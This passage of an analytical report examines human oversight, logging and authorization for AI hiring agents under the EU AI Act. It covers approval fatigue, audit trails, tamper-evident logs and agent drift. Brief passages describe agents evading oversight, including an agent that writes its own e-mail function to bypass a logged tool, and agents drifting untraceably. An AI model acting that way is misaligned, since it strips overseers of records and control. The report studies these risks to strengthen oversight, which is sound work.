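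The professionals did not follow either system blindly. Even when the AI system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences.

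The result weakens the case for using override rates as proof of oversight, as employers may be tempted to do. Recruiters who overrule the agent in a fifth of cases are clearly exercising some independence, but the rate does not show whether they overruled the agent's mistakes or its correct decisions.

The American experiment, by contrast, found that people deferred strongly to AI advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, in 1,526 scenarios. The candidates were equally well qualified, and their names and memberships indicated whether they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI system favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to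 90% of the time.

Differences between the experiments help reconcile the two findings. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the CVs were about equally good, so the recommendation was one of the few things that set candidates apart, and following it carried no penalty. The European professionals had their own reasons to disagree with the recommendations, because they had money at stake and saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview scores. Neither experiment gives much support to the idea that a human reviewer filters out an AI system's bias.

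In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues also found that participants who had worked in hiring were as easy to sway as the others. But participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. This suggests that a recruiter's years in the job are weak evidence of "competence" to oversee an agent, and that training could matter if someone measures whether it works.

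Oversight is difficult partly because some errors are hard to detect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar on human oversight, says that error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A wrongly rejected candidate usually looks much like a rightly rejected one, so even an able recruiter with a working override button may have no evidence of which rejections were wrong.

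In follow-up interviews, the European professionals asked for guidance on when to override the system and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They also tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, so the "authority" in Article 26 may have little effect if the employer rewards speed. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's own summary, states that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. It recommends clear rules for overriding, continuous monitoring of results, and data that shows decision-makers their own performance and possible biases. It also expresses hope that the findings will inform standards and guidelines under the Act.

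### How people answer an agent's requests

In both hiring experiments, the AI system only advised and people decided. An agent takes actions itself, either asking for permission first or continuing until somebody stops it. Most of the data on how people oversee agents comes from programmers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the largest figures. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published them in August to promote a feature of its coding agent that replaces most permission requests with an automated check. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Because most requests are harmless, that rate alone proves little, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, at some point in each session, swapped the text of one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers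 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk. People may be more careful with their own files. But the artificial setting alone does not easily explain the decline during a session, because it stayed the same throughout. The decline is also a concern for a reviewer who faces 2,000 recruitment decisions a day. Another Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

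An experiment with ordinary consumers gave a somewhat better result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, close to the recruitment reviewers' 10.8, and they only had to read a short description.

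Another group in the same experiment set standing rules beforehand for what the assistant could always do, could never do, or had to ask about. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then mostly said yes when asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Participants in all groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so a staff survey in which recruiters say they feel in charge of the agent would also be weak evidence.

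The information shown in each request matters, as does the number of requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects, so users could not make an informed choice. A recruitment agent that asks "Reject candidate 2,317?" without giving the reason has the same problem.

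People often fail to notice that their attention has slipped. In a preliminary study with 12 users, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that participants could describe reduced oversight in general but might not recognise it while it was happening. This makes it harder to meet Article 14(4), which requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning in the manual is unlikely to be enough. A more useful measure could be for the provider to have the system interrupt a reviewer who has accepted 100 of its rejections in a row.

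Some evidence suggests that people oversee agents better when they review plans instead of individual requests. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. Plans may need changes more often than commands do, but they also come up less often and give the user more to consider. In recruitment, the equivalent would be for a recruiter to approve the criteria and cut-off for each vacancy before the agent opens the first CV.

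Users also move towards monitoring of their own accord. Another Anthropic study examined how people use its coding agent. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users granted the agent more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual.

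Anthropic's answer is an automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. A provider of a high-risk agent should probably include a similar check among its oversight measures. But the check can't replace the human overseer, because Articles 14 and 26 require oversight by natural persons. Somebody still has to monitor what the check blocks and find out what it misses.

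The experiments also suggest how an employer could prove that its oversight works. It could add fictitious applications to the reviewers' queue, for example from an excellent candidate whom the agent appears to have rejected, and count how many of these mistakes the reviewers correct. The Act does not require such tests, but they would cover what the checks proposed by Buscemi and colleagues leave out, and they would show whether reviewers make better decisions with 216 seconds per case than with 10.8.

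### Whether anyone can oversee an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues see a more basic problem than weak reviewers. They argue that Article 14(4) assumes people can follow what a system does in real time and halt or reverse its actions, and that this kind of control is hard to establish over agents.

Agents can be hard to oversee because they may work faster than any person can read, may pass tasks to other agents, and reach decisions in ways people understand only to a limited extent. An automatic emergency stop works only if somebody has foreseen the events that should trigger it, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do harm that nobody foresaw. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which does not exist for some actions, such as sending confidential data to an outsider. The agent provider may also lack the information it needs to help overseers, since Gardhouse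 and colleagues consider the model providers' disclosure duties too general for hands-on oversight.

An agent may also evade oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the compliance problems specific to agents and traces the risk to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for its results.

Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so nobody has to follow each of the agent's steps if less oversight is enough to control the risk. The article also doesn't require every action to be reversible. Overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and if they can override it before it takes effect, they don't need to be able to reverse it later. The stop button has to bring the system to a safe halt, but it doesn't have to undo what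 the system has already done.

This reply is convincing in the case of the recruitment agent. Hiring takes weeks, so delaying each rejection by a day does little harm and gives people time to step in. If a wrong rejection goes out, the employer can contact the candidate again as long as the job is open. The objection about understanding is harder to answer, because a recruiter can see the agent's ranking and stated reasons but cannot tell whether those reasons produced the ranking. Monitoring rejection rates and careful sampling help, since both can reveal a fault even when nobody can explain it.

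The reply is weaker for agents that act quickly and irreversibly, such as those that control an electricity grid. The rule in Article 14(3) can also count against the reply, because it requires stronger oversight as autonomy and risk increase and contains no exemption for systems that are too fast or too complicated to oversee. The phrase "when technically feasible" applies only to measures built into the system. If those are not feasible and no measure the deployer could take would work, the provider still has to meet the general rule that people can oversee the system effectively.

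On that reading, Gardhouse and colleagues have described agents that a provider may not lawfully sell for high-risk uses. Nannini and colleagues similarly conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. A provider would have to limit what such an agent can do, slow it down or make it wait for a person before any irreversible step. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this kind of oversight is expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

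## Logs and audit trails: what must be recorded and kept

Reviewers who check a sample of the agent's 4,000 daily decisions need a record of those decisions, and so does an authority that later checks the reviewers. Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can keep such a record automatically. Articles 19 and 26(6) require whoever controls the logs to keep them for at least six months. These articles don't specify most of what the logs must contain, including whether a log must name anyone who let the agent act.

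### What the system must be able to record

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Omnibus did not change the wording of these rules. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system", so a recruiter's own notes don't satisfy it, however thorough. The system must be able to record events throughout its lifetime, but the records need to be kept for a much shorter period.

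Under Article 12(2), the system must be able to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a "substantial modification"
- helping the provider with post-market monitoring, which means collecting data on how the system performs after the sale
- helping the deployer monitor the system's operation.

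The first purpose would cover a sudden rise in the recruitment agent's rejections of women. For the second, the software firm would compare error rates across its customers, and for the third, the employer's recruiters would watch their own figures. None of the purposes is to help a candidate challenge a rejection or to establish who allowed it.

Article 12(2) requires a level of "traceability" that suits the system's intended purpose. The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, defines this as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could pass that test by showing that version 4.2 of the agent was running and sorting job applications, without showing whether it was right to reject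 a particular candidate.

Article 12 requires only that the system be able to record events. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover logs that the system has "automatically generated", and neither expressly requires the employer to keep logging switched on. An employer that switched it off would still have a weak defence, because it must monitor the agent and follow the instructions for use, which have to describe, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The provider can avoid the problem by not letting employers switch logging off.

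### Six months or longer

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs "under their control" for at least six months, or longer if the system's intended purpose calls for it, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

If the agent sends a rejection on 15 February 2028, the employer must normally keep the log entry until at least 15 August. It may need to keep the entry longer if, for example, national law gives candidates a year to bring a discrimination claim. An employer that deletes its logs after six months may then have no records left to defend itself with.

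The draft standard is stricter when a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm. The provider must then arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. prEN 18229-1 counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the person affected doesn't know about it. A discriminatory rejection is arguably irreversible once somebody else has the job, and an employer that fills five posts a year may need several years of data to notice a pattern. On that reading, six months would be too short for many employers.

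Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but can delete logs sooner, so an authority investigating in the third year may find a full description of the agent's design and no record of what it did.

### Logs, documentation, audit trails and explanations

*Recital 71*, a part of the Act's preamble that the European Commission publishes online, distinguishes technical documentation from logs. Technical documentation covers the system's algorithms, data, training, testing and risk management. The provider writes it before selling the system and can use the same documentation for every customer. It might show that the agent's designers made it ignore photographs, but only a log would show that the agent rejected candidate 2,317 on a Tuesday morning.

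An audit trail links the log to other records, such as the approval of the vacancy, the reviewers' duty rota and the mail server's delivery record, so that an outsider can follow the case from the decision to fill the post to the rejection e-mail. The Act requires some of these records, but its logging rules do not require anyone to link them.

An explanation gives a person the reasons for a decision in a form they can understand. A log can supply facts for the explanation, such as a score of 41 points, but a score is not a reason. If the log contains a reason written by the language model, the entry proves only that the model wrote it.

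### A sample entry

The following entry is fictional. "Act" means the field follows from the text of Article 12, "standards" means one of the two draft standards describes that kind of information, and "prudent" means the provider would be sensible to include the field anyway.

| Field | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Rejection sent | Act |
| Time | 15 February 2028, 09:41:07, UTC+1 | Standards |
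| Source | Agent version 4.2, e-mail component | Standards |
| Input | Reference to application 2,317 | Standards |
| Output | 41 points, cut-off 60, reject | Standards |
| Linked entries | CV read, score assigned, 24-hour hold started | Standards |
| Human review | None during the hold | Standards |
| Severity | Routine | Standards |
| Model | Name and version of the general-purpose AI model | Prudent |
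| Stated reason | "No experience of shift planning" | Prudent |
| Cut-off approved by | Head of recruitment, 7 February 2028 | Prudent |
| Integrity check | Digital fingerprint of the previous entry | Prudent |

The Act implies only that the agent must log each rejection, not what the entry must contain, since Article 12 prescribes minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. A rejection is the most consequential thing the agent does, so it is relevant to monitoring the agent's operation. Daily totals are not enough, because under Article 14 overseers must be able to override the agent in any particular situation, and they can't do that with a total.

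The middle rows are based on drafts that may change. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European edition of draft ISO/IEC 24970, lists possible parts of a log entry: a timestamp, a source, an event code, the recorded data and a severity level. It recommends timestamps but does not require them. The system must be able to link entries, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. According to Smith, neither standard was final in June 2026. A standards catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18229-1, about six months before the duty starts.

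Both drafts largely let the provider decide which events to log, based on its risk analysis. Under the CEN draft, the provider must explain and justify its selection criteria in the technical documentation, so an authority could at least ask why the agent logs rejections but not, for example, its web searches.

The row on human review is based partly on a note in prEN 18229-1. The standard's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. If a reviewer was supposed to open the file during the 24-hour hold and nobody did, that can be an event. A provider that logs only overrides would have no record of missed reviews.

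Organizations probably have to record a change of model when it happens, because the change might be a substantial modification. Including the model's version in every log entry is convenient but not required.

### What an investigator could not learn from it

Suppose an authority asks whether anyone could have stopped this rejection. The entry shows a 24-hour hold with no review, but not whether a reviewer with full powers ignored the file or the only reviewer was on holiday.

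*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) states this problem as a general test. A record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about particular events only if some procedure can reach the correct answer from the record's content. This is impossible if two different courses of events leave identical records but require different answers.

According to Janssen, a record that passes the test needs a label that connects the event to a legal category, such as "health data" or "external recipient". It must also show the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from or whether a permission was valid at the time of use. A log that lacks these can be grounds for suspicion, but it is not enough to establish a finding.

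Janssen applies this to four questions. A bare log isn't enough to answer any of them, because it shows only that an action occurred, when it occurred, and whether the system permitted it. The sample entry has more detail but is little better.

| Question | What the sample entry shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The agent processed application 2,317 | Whether the CV contained health data, and whose servers received it |
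| Was a human able to intervene? | A 24-hour hold passed without a review | Whether a reviewer with the power to stop the e-mail was available |
| Did an information barrier hold? | The application and the score | Whether anything from a file closed to recruiters, such as a staff complaint, influenced the score |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | The head of recruitment approved the cut-off on 7 February | Whether the approval covered this vacancy and still stood on 15 February |

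More log entries may not help answer the third question. The agent may have permission to read staff complaints for one task and to rank internal applicants for another, so each action looks proper in the log. The breach occurs when information from a complaint affects an applicant's score, and people can find it only if the log traces that path. Even a log with labels and relations would miss information that travels inside the model or that an employee copies from one screen to another.

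The core of the argument is nearly self-evident, since nobody can read a fact from a record that doesn't contain it. Janssen accepts that the test would be trivial if records in use already had the necessary labels and relations. To find out whether they do, he proposes giving three groups of experts the same cases, each group with richer records than the last. If the group with bare logs does as well as the group with the richest records, the theory is wrong or trivial. He had not run the experiment when the paper appeared in July.

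An investigator can also use records other than the log. The duty rota might show who was available on 14 February, and the identity system might show whether that person could log in. The log therefore need not contain every fact, provided that somebody keeps the rest and can match them to the log entry. The test is most useful to a provider before the sale, to check which questions could be answered from its records.

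Janssen relies on Article 14 and does not claim that Article 12 requires labels or relations. He argues that a record that cannot be used to answer a question about oversight cannot serve as evidence that effective oversight was possible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for conformity where people and a high-risk AI system work together, because serious failures often come from unclear roles, delegation and the way people exercise oversight.

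Janssen's reading fits the text better. Article 12(2) concerns the traceability of "the functioning of a high-risk AI system", and a manager's delegation to a recruiter is not obviously part of that. The legislators also could have extended the biometric rule to other systems if they had wanted every high-risk log to identify the people involved. The opposing argument still has some force, because the logs must also support the employer's monitoring, which people carry out.

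Janssen's test leaves out fairness because whether an agent discriminates depends on many decisions taken together. It also leaves out robustness and explainability. An employer could have a complete record of who authorized what and still need a statistical analysis to find out whether its agent treats women fairly.

### Logs held by three organizations

The record of one rejection is usually spread over several companies. The model provider may have the text the agent submitted and the model's reply. The agent provider may have the sequence of steps the agent took. The employer has the application, the reviewers' actions and the sent e-mail.

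The retention rules in Articles 19 and 26(6) bind the provider and the deployer of the high-risk system. They do not require the model provider to keep a record of each request. If the model provider deletes requests after 30 days, the agent provider's log may soon refer to an exchange that nobody can retrieve.

The agent provider can prevent this by storing what it needs from each exchange in its own log. Alternatively, it can use the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires with its suppliers to set how long they keep requests and to secure a right to retrieve them.

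Whether the agent provider or the employer must keep the logs depends largely on who controls them, and the retention rules don't define "control". The employer clearly controls most of the logs if the agent runs on the employer's servers, while the provider controls them if the agent runs in the provider's cloud and the employer sees only a dashboard. An employer that can export the full logs at any time may or may not control them, so the safe course is to assume that it does.

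The contract with the provider should give the employer regular exports of the logs in a format that it can read without the provider's software. Leaving all the logs with the provider might avoid the retention duty, but the employer still has to monitor the agent, and it may have to defend a rejection after the provider has gone out of business or become its opponent in court.

It also has to be possible to match the three sets of records. In February, 09:41 in Brussels is 00:41 in California, so a log without time zones can put the steps in the wrong order. Matching is much easier if the agent passes along a shared case number with every request. The CEN draft mentions handoffs between AI systems as something to log and calls for a way to determine the time zone, but the firms still have to agree on a common identifier.

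### Logs that the employer could alter

An employer has a motive to edit its logs if a job candidate sues. The Act's logging rules do not require logs to be tamper-proof. Article 15 requires protection against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses in the system, but this is unlikely to cover an administrator who removes an entry at the employer's request.

Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their oversight checks, but they take that item from an auditors' manual published by ISACA, a professional association. The CEN draft requires the organization to identify its requirements for log integrity but does not prescribe a technique.

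The usual technique relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. If each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, anyone who alters an old entry must also recalculate every later hash to hide the change.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, an experimental program that uses a more efficient arrangement called a Merkle tree. PunkGo hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash represents the whole log. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000, it supplies one hash for each level of the tree. There are 14 levels, because 2<sup>14</sup> is the first power of two above 10,000. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 448 bytes, the size Zhang reports.

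PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second. If the recruitment agent took 20 recorded actions for each of 4,000 applications a day, PunkGo would need about 200 seconds a day to handle them, so processing time is a weak excuse for leaving out tamper evidence.

PunkGo prevents an AI agent from rewriting the history through the program, but anyone with full control of the computer, such as an employer that runs the agent on its own servers, can stop the program, edit the stored data and build a new tree. Zhang excludes this attack from the design's guarantees.

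One remedy is to send the top hash to an outsider every evening. If the employer later changes an entry, the new top hash no longer matches the outsider's copy. The employer could still alter the day's entries before the hash is sent, so sending it more often gives better protection. Zhang lists specially protected hardware and outside copies of the top hash as ways to strengthen the design, but PunkGo did not yet use either.

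Tamper evidence also can't correct an entry that was wrong or incomplete when it was recorded. If the system records "reviewed" whenever someone opens a file, the hashes will show that the entry is unaltered even if nobody reviewed the file.

### What agent software records

Kaptein and colleagues cite a 2026 KPMG survey in which 75% of leaders at large companies named security, compliance and auditability as the most critical requirements for deploying agents.

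As of February 2026, Zhang found no system that produced a tamper-evident record of an agent's actions that outsiders could verify independently. AIOS, an operating system for agents, had no audit log. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, could pause for human approval but produced no verifiable history of those approvals. OpenAI's development kit had a setting that made an action wait for approval, which Zhang describes as a simple on-off switch.

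Zhang was presenting an alternative to these products and had reason to stress their gaps. Three building kits are also weak evidence about finished hiring software, because its makers can add their own logs. An ordinary log may also satisfy Article 12 without cryptographic proof. An employer can learn more by asking the agent provider for the complete log of one test application before signing the contract. If the export contains only a score and a date, the employer will know which records it has to add.

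### Half a million CVs

The easiest way to make a log complete is to store everything the agent reads and writes. At 4,000 applications a day, the employer would have copies of 520,000 applications after six months of working days. Many would contain addresses, photographs or mentions of an illness that explains a gap in employment.

The GDPR requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need for a purpose and to keep it no longer than they need it. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. But the GDPR sets no fixed period for hiring logs, so it will rarely give an employer a clear instruction to delete them before six months. The GDPR will probably mainly affect what the logs contain.

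The sample entry therefore refers to application 2,317 without copying it. The CV stays in the employer's applicant database, where fewer people can see it and a separate deletion rule applies. This works only if the employer keeps CVs and logs for the same length of time. If it deletes CVs after three months and logs after six, for three months it can prove that the agent gave someone 41 points but not what the agent had read.

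If the employer removes all information on gender from the log, it can't use the log to check whether the agent rejects women more often. It could calculate rejection rates separately, under the strict conditions for using sensitive data, and keep only the totals with the log. It could then monitor the agent without labelling every entry with the candidate's sex or ethnic origin.

Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks its chain of hashes. The usual solution is to keep the personal data outside the chain and put only its hash inside, so that the employer can delete the data and leave the chain intact. The employer should also mix a random number into each hash and delete that number along with the data. Otherwise, somebody could test guesses about a candidate until one produced the same hash.

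The logs also contain data about employees. A record showing that a reviewer spends 10.8 seconds on each case is useful evidence about oversight, but it also measures the reviewer's performance. An employer that wants honest reviews should decide in advance who may see those times and for what purpose.

The CEN draft leaves these choices to the organization but requires the technical documentation to explain and justify any limits placed on logging for privacy reasons. A provider that decides not to store the agent's full instructions and replies should write down why, because an authority may otherwise mistake the gap for carelessness.

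### When the agent changes by itself

An agent's behaviour can drift, meaning that it changes gradually even though nobody has installed a new version. So even if a log records "version 4.2" for every decision, the system that made the later decisions may not be the same as the one that made the earlier ones.

Memory is one reason an agent can later give an identical CV a different score, even though the program and the model are the same. Suppose the agent stores notes on how recruiters respond to its decisions. A recruiter reverses three rejections of candidates from a local college, so the agent notes that the employer likes that college and begins to score its graduates higher.

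New tools are another cause. An agent that may search the web could start looking up candidates' social media profiles because this once helped it resolve an unclear CV. Kaptein and colleagues describe agents that can write code, change their own instructions or create lasting tools while they run. In their example, an agent writes its own function for sending e-mail and so bypasses the controlled e-mail tool. If the logging is built into the controlled tool, those e-mails won't be logged. Kaptein and colleagues call this an emerging risk, since most agents that companies used in early 2026 could not run code without restrictions.

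The Act deals with such changes mainly through the concept of substantial modification. Under Article 3(23), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

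A provider can therefore plan for some drift. It might assess the agent on the basis that recruiters' feedback can move a score by up to five points, and describe this in the instructions for use, which must cover changes the provider determined in advance. The preference for the local college would be a planned change if it moved scores by no more than five points. If the agent began to use social media profiles that reveal candidates' religion, the provider would struggle to argue that it had planned for this and that the system still complied.

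It is less clear who is responsible for a change that nobody decided on. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider. The employer's recruiters caused the agent's new preference, but only by correcting its mistakes, which is what overseers are supposed to do. Treating those corrections as a substantial modification would punish the employer for its oversight. The more sensible reading is that a provider that sells an agent with a memory is responsible for the memory's effects in normal use.

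Article 12(2) requires the system to record events that help identify a possible substantial modification. For an agent with a memory, that should include every new or changed note, new tool and change to its standing instructions. The provider could also have the agent score the same 100 fictitious applications every week. If the scores change, something has changed in the system or its setup, even if no single log entry shows what.

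Nannini and colleagues base their conclusion about untraceable drift on this boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification. A provider that can't trace how its agent has changed can't tell which side of the boundary the agent is on, so it can't show that the system on the market is still the one it assessed. The argument is sound for untraceable drift, but it applies to fewer agents than it may appear to, because a provider doesn't need to understand every change inside the model. Logging the agent's memory and tools and repeating a fixed test would make much of the drift traceable.

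The word "currently" in the paper's conclusion also needs care, because the paper dates from 7 April 2026 and relies on the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus. The final version entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the requirements that such agents would fail do not apply to hiring tools until 2 December 2027. Providers have more time to make drift traceable, but the Omnibus did not relax Article 12's requirement to do so.

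## Authorization: who allowed the agent to act

The sample log entry for candidate 2,317 includes a field showing that the head of recruitment approved the cut-off on 7 February 2028. The logging rules do not require this field, but without it, an authority could see that the agent rejected the candidate and not who had allowed it to. No article of the AI Act expressly requires the employer or the agent provider to record this for every rejection, but Nannini and colleagues derive such a duty from the rules on human oversight. If they are right, an employer that does not keep this record can break the law even when the rejection itself is correct.

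### Permission, approval, delegation and accountability

People use "authorization" for several different things, and a company can have one of them without the others.

| Meaning | Recruitment example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Technical permission | The mail server accepts messages from the agent's account | Whether anyone wanted the agent to send this message |
| Approval of one action | A recruiter confirms the proposed rejection of candidate 2,317 | Whether the recruiter had the authority to decide, and read the application |
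| Standing delegation | The head of recruitment allows all rejections below 60 points for one vacancy until 31 March | Whether a particular rejection stays within those limits |
| Accountability for the result | The employer answers for the rejection | Whether anyone knew about it beforehand |

Companies most often confuse technical permission with the other kinds of authorization. Knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may act for a particular person or task, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of 89 sources. Suppose a junior recruiter has no access to salary files but the agent does. The recruiter asks the agent which candidates would earn less than current staff, and the agent checks the salary files to answer. Every system accepted a valid password, yet nobody with authority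 over the salary files allowed the recruiter to see them. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem.

Nannini and colleagues similarly distinguish permission from authority. They use "permission" to mean blocking actions that the rules disallow, and "authority" to mean that the right person exercises informed judgement over a consequential action before it happens.

According to Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority's February 2026 guidance on AI agents confirmed that an agent's autonomy does not displace legal responsibility. The organization that deploys the agent and determines why it processes personal data remains responsible for the processing. An employer therefore can't escape responsibility for a rejection by showing that no one authorized it.

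### Where the Act asks for names

The AI Act's most explicit rules on who must allow or confirm the use of a system are about biometric identification, such as matching a face in a camera recording against a database.

The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls for "an express and specific authorisation" from a court or an independent administrative authority each time the police use real-time identification in public places. When the police search recordings afterwards for a particular suspect, Article 26(10) gives them up to 48 hours to request authorization. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. They must also document each use in the police file.

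Under Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification in general, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate. Article 12(3) requires the system to be able to log who those people were, the period of use, the database it searched and the input that produced the match, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

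Even this logging rule covers only the people who checked the match, not the manager who decided to run the system that day.

A hiring agent falls under none of these provisions. Article 26(2) requires the employer to assign oversight to people who have authority, but one document naming two reviewers can meet this requirement for thousands of rejections. The agent provider's quality management system must include an accountability framework, which covers responsibilities inside the provider's own company. The Act has no general article on authorization chains, the grants of permission that lead from a person to an agent's particular action. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on AI agents as "only preliminary".

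### The strict reading

The argument for a duty to record authorization has three premises:

1. People must actually oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use.
2. The organization must be able to demonstrate that they did.
3. For a given action, it can't demonstrate this without a record of who had authority over the action and what that person decided.

If all three hold, an organization that lacks such records can't show that it complied, however good its agent's decisions are.

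Nannini and colleagues propose the most demanding version. They want infrastructure that assigns every proposed action to a precise level of oversight, logs the notice sent to the responsible person, and records that person's decision and reasons. The resulting evidence traces each action from proposal through risk assessment to the human decision and the outcome. They argue that without such continuous records, a provider can show only that it designed oversight, not that anyone carried it out.

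Nannini and colleagues accept that the required human oversight may range from a later audit to live supervision to approval of each action in advance, depending on the risk that remains after other safeguards. They would set the level of oversight by placing each action in a hierarchy. For the recruitment agent, the domain might be employment, the process filling a vacancy, the type of decision rejecting a candidate, and the action rejecting candidate 2,317. The action inherits its risk profile and responsible person from the levels above, and live data can then raise the level of oversight.

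One example is a credit score close to the threshold, where a mistake is more likely to change the result. In recruitment, a rejection at 41 points might only need to be checked later as part of a sample, while one at 59 would wait for a recruiter. Meanwhile, the agent could continue with any work that did not depend on the recruiter's answer.

The proposal is unclear about the rejection at 41 points. Nannini and colleagues want a person to decide on every proposed action and give reasons, but if checking a sample later is enough, nobody decides on most candidates. Taken literally, the requirement would again leave reviewers with 10.8 seconds per application. A more workable version would treat the standing delegation as the human decision. Each log entry would then need only a link to a valid delegation, which software can add easily.

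Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring graduated oversight, and write that no existing infrastructure for controlling agents at run time meets that requirement. If they are right, every provider of a high-risk agent would be in breach when the duties start, unless someone builds the infrastructure first. Product-safety law can have this effect, since it doesn't guarantee that every product will be lawful. But the paper's conclusion is much narrower and excludes only high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably.

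### Whether Article 14 requires oversight to happen

Article 14 requires providers to design and develop systems so that people "can" effectively oversee them during the period of use. Nannini and colleagues write that the article requires effective oversight during use, as opposed to provision for oversight at the design stage, but the text points the other way. The reference to the period of use determines when people must be able to oversee the system, without requiring that they do so.

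A strict reader can answer that Article 26 requires the employer to assign overseers, follow the instructions for use and monitor the agent. Together, these duties mean that people have to do some overseeing, so the premise holds. But the duty falls on the employer, which weakens the next step of the argument.

### Who has to demonstrate it

Article 16(k) requires a provider to demonstrate, on a reasoned request from an authority, that its system meets the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. That section includes Article 14, so an agent's provider must prove that people can oversee the agent. Article 21 also requires the provider to hand over the necessary documentation and any logs under its control in response to such a request.

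The employer's duties are in Section 3, outside the scope of Article 16(k). Article 26(12), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to "cooperate" with the authorities but contains no matching duty to demonstrate compliance. The express burden of proof therefore falls on the agent provider, while the employer's staff do the overseeing. The provider must monitor how its agent performs after the sale, but it can't prove what two recruiters at a customer's office did on 14 February, and the Act does not clearly require it to.

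Some deployers, such as city councils, must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a hiring agent. The assessment must describe how they will implement human oversight. A private employer that provides no public services does not need this assessment for recruitment.

The strict reader is still right that an employer that cannot say who was overseeing its agent will find it hard to cooperate convincingly. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists missing documentation of human oversight among the common gaps at deployers. Data-protection law also requires organizations to demonstrate compliance, but with its own rules. Even so, the duty to cooperate does not require an employer to keep a signed decision for every rejection.

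### Whether only a record of each action will do

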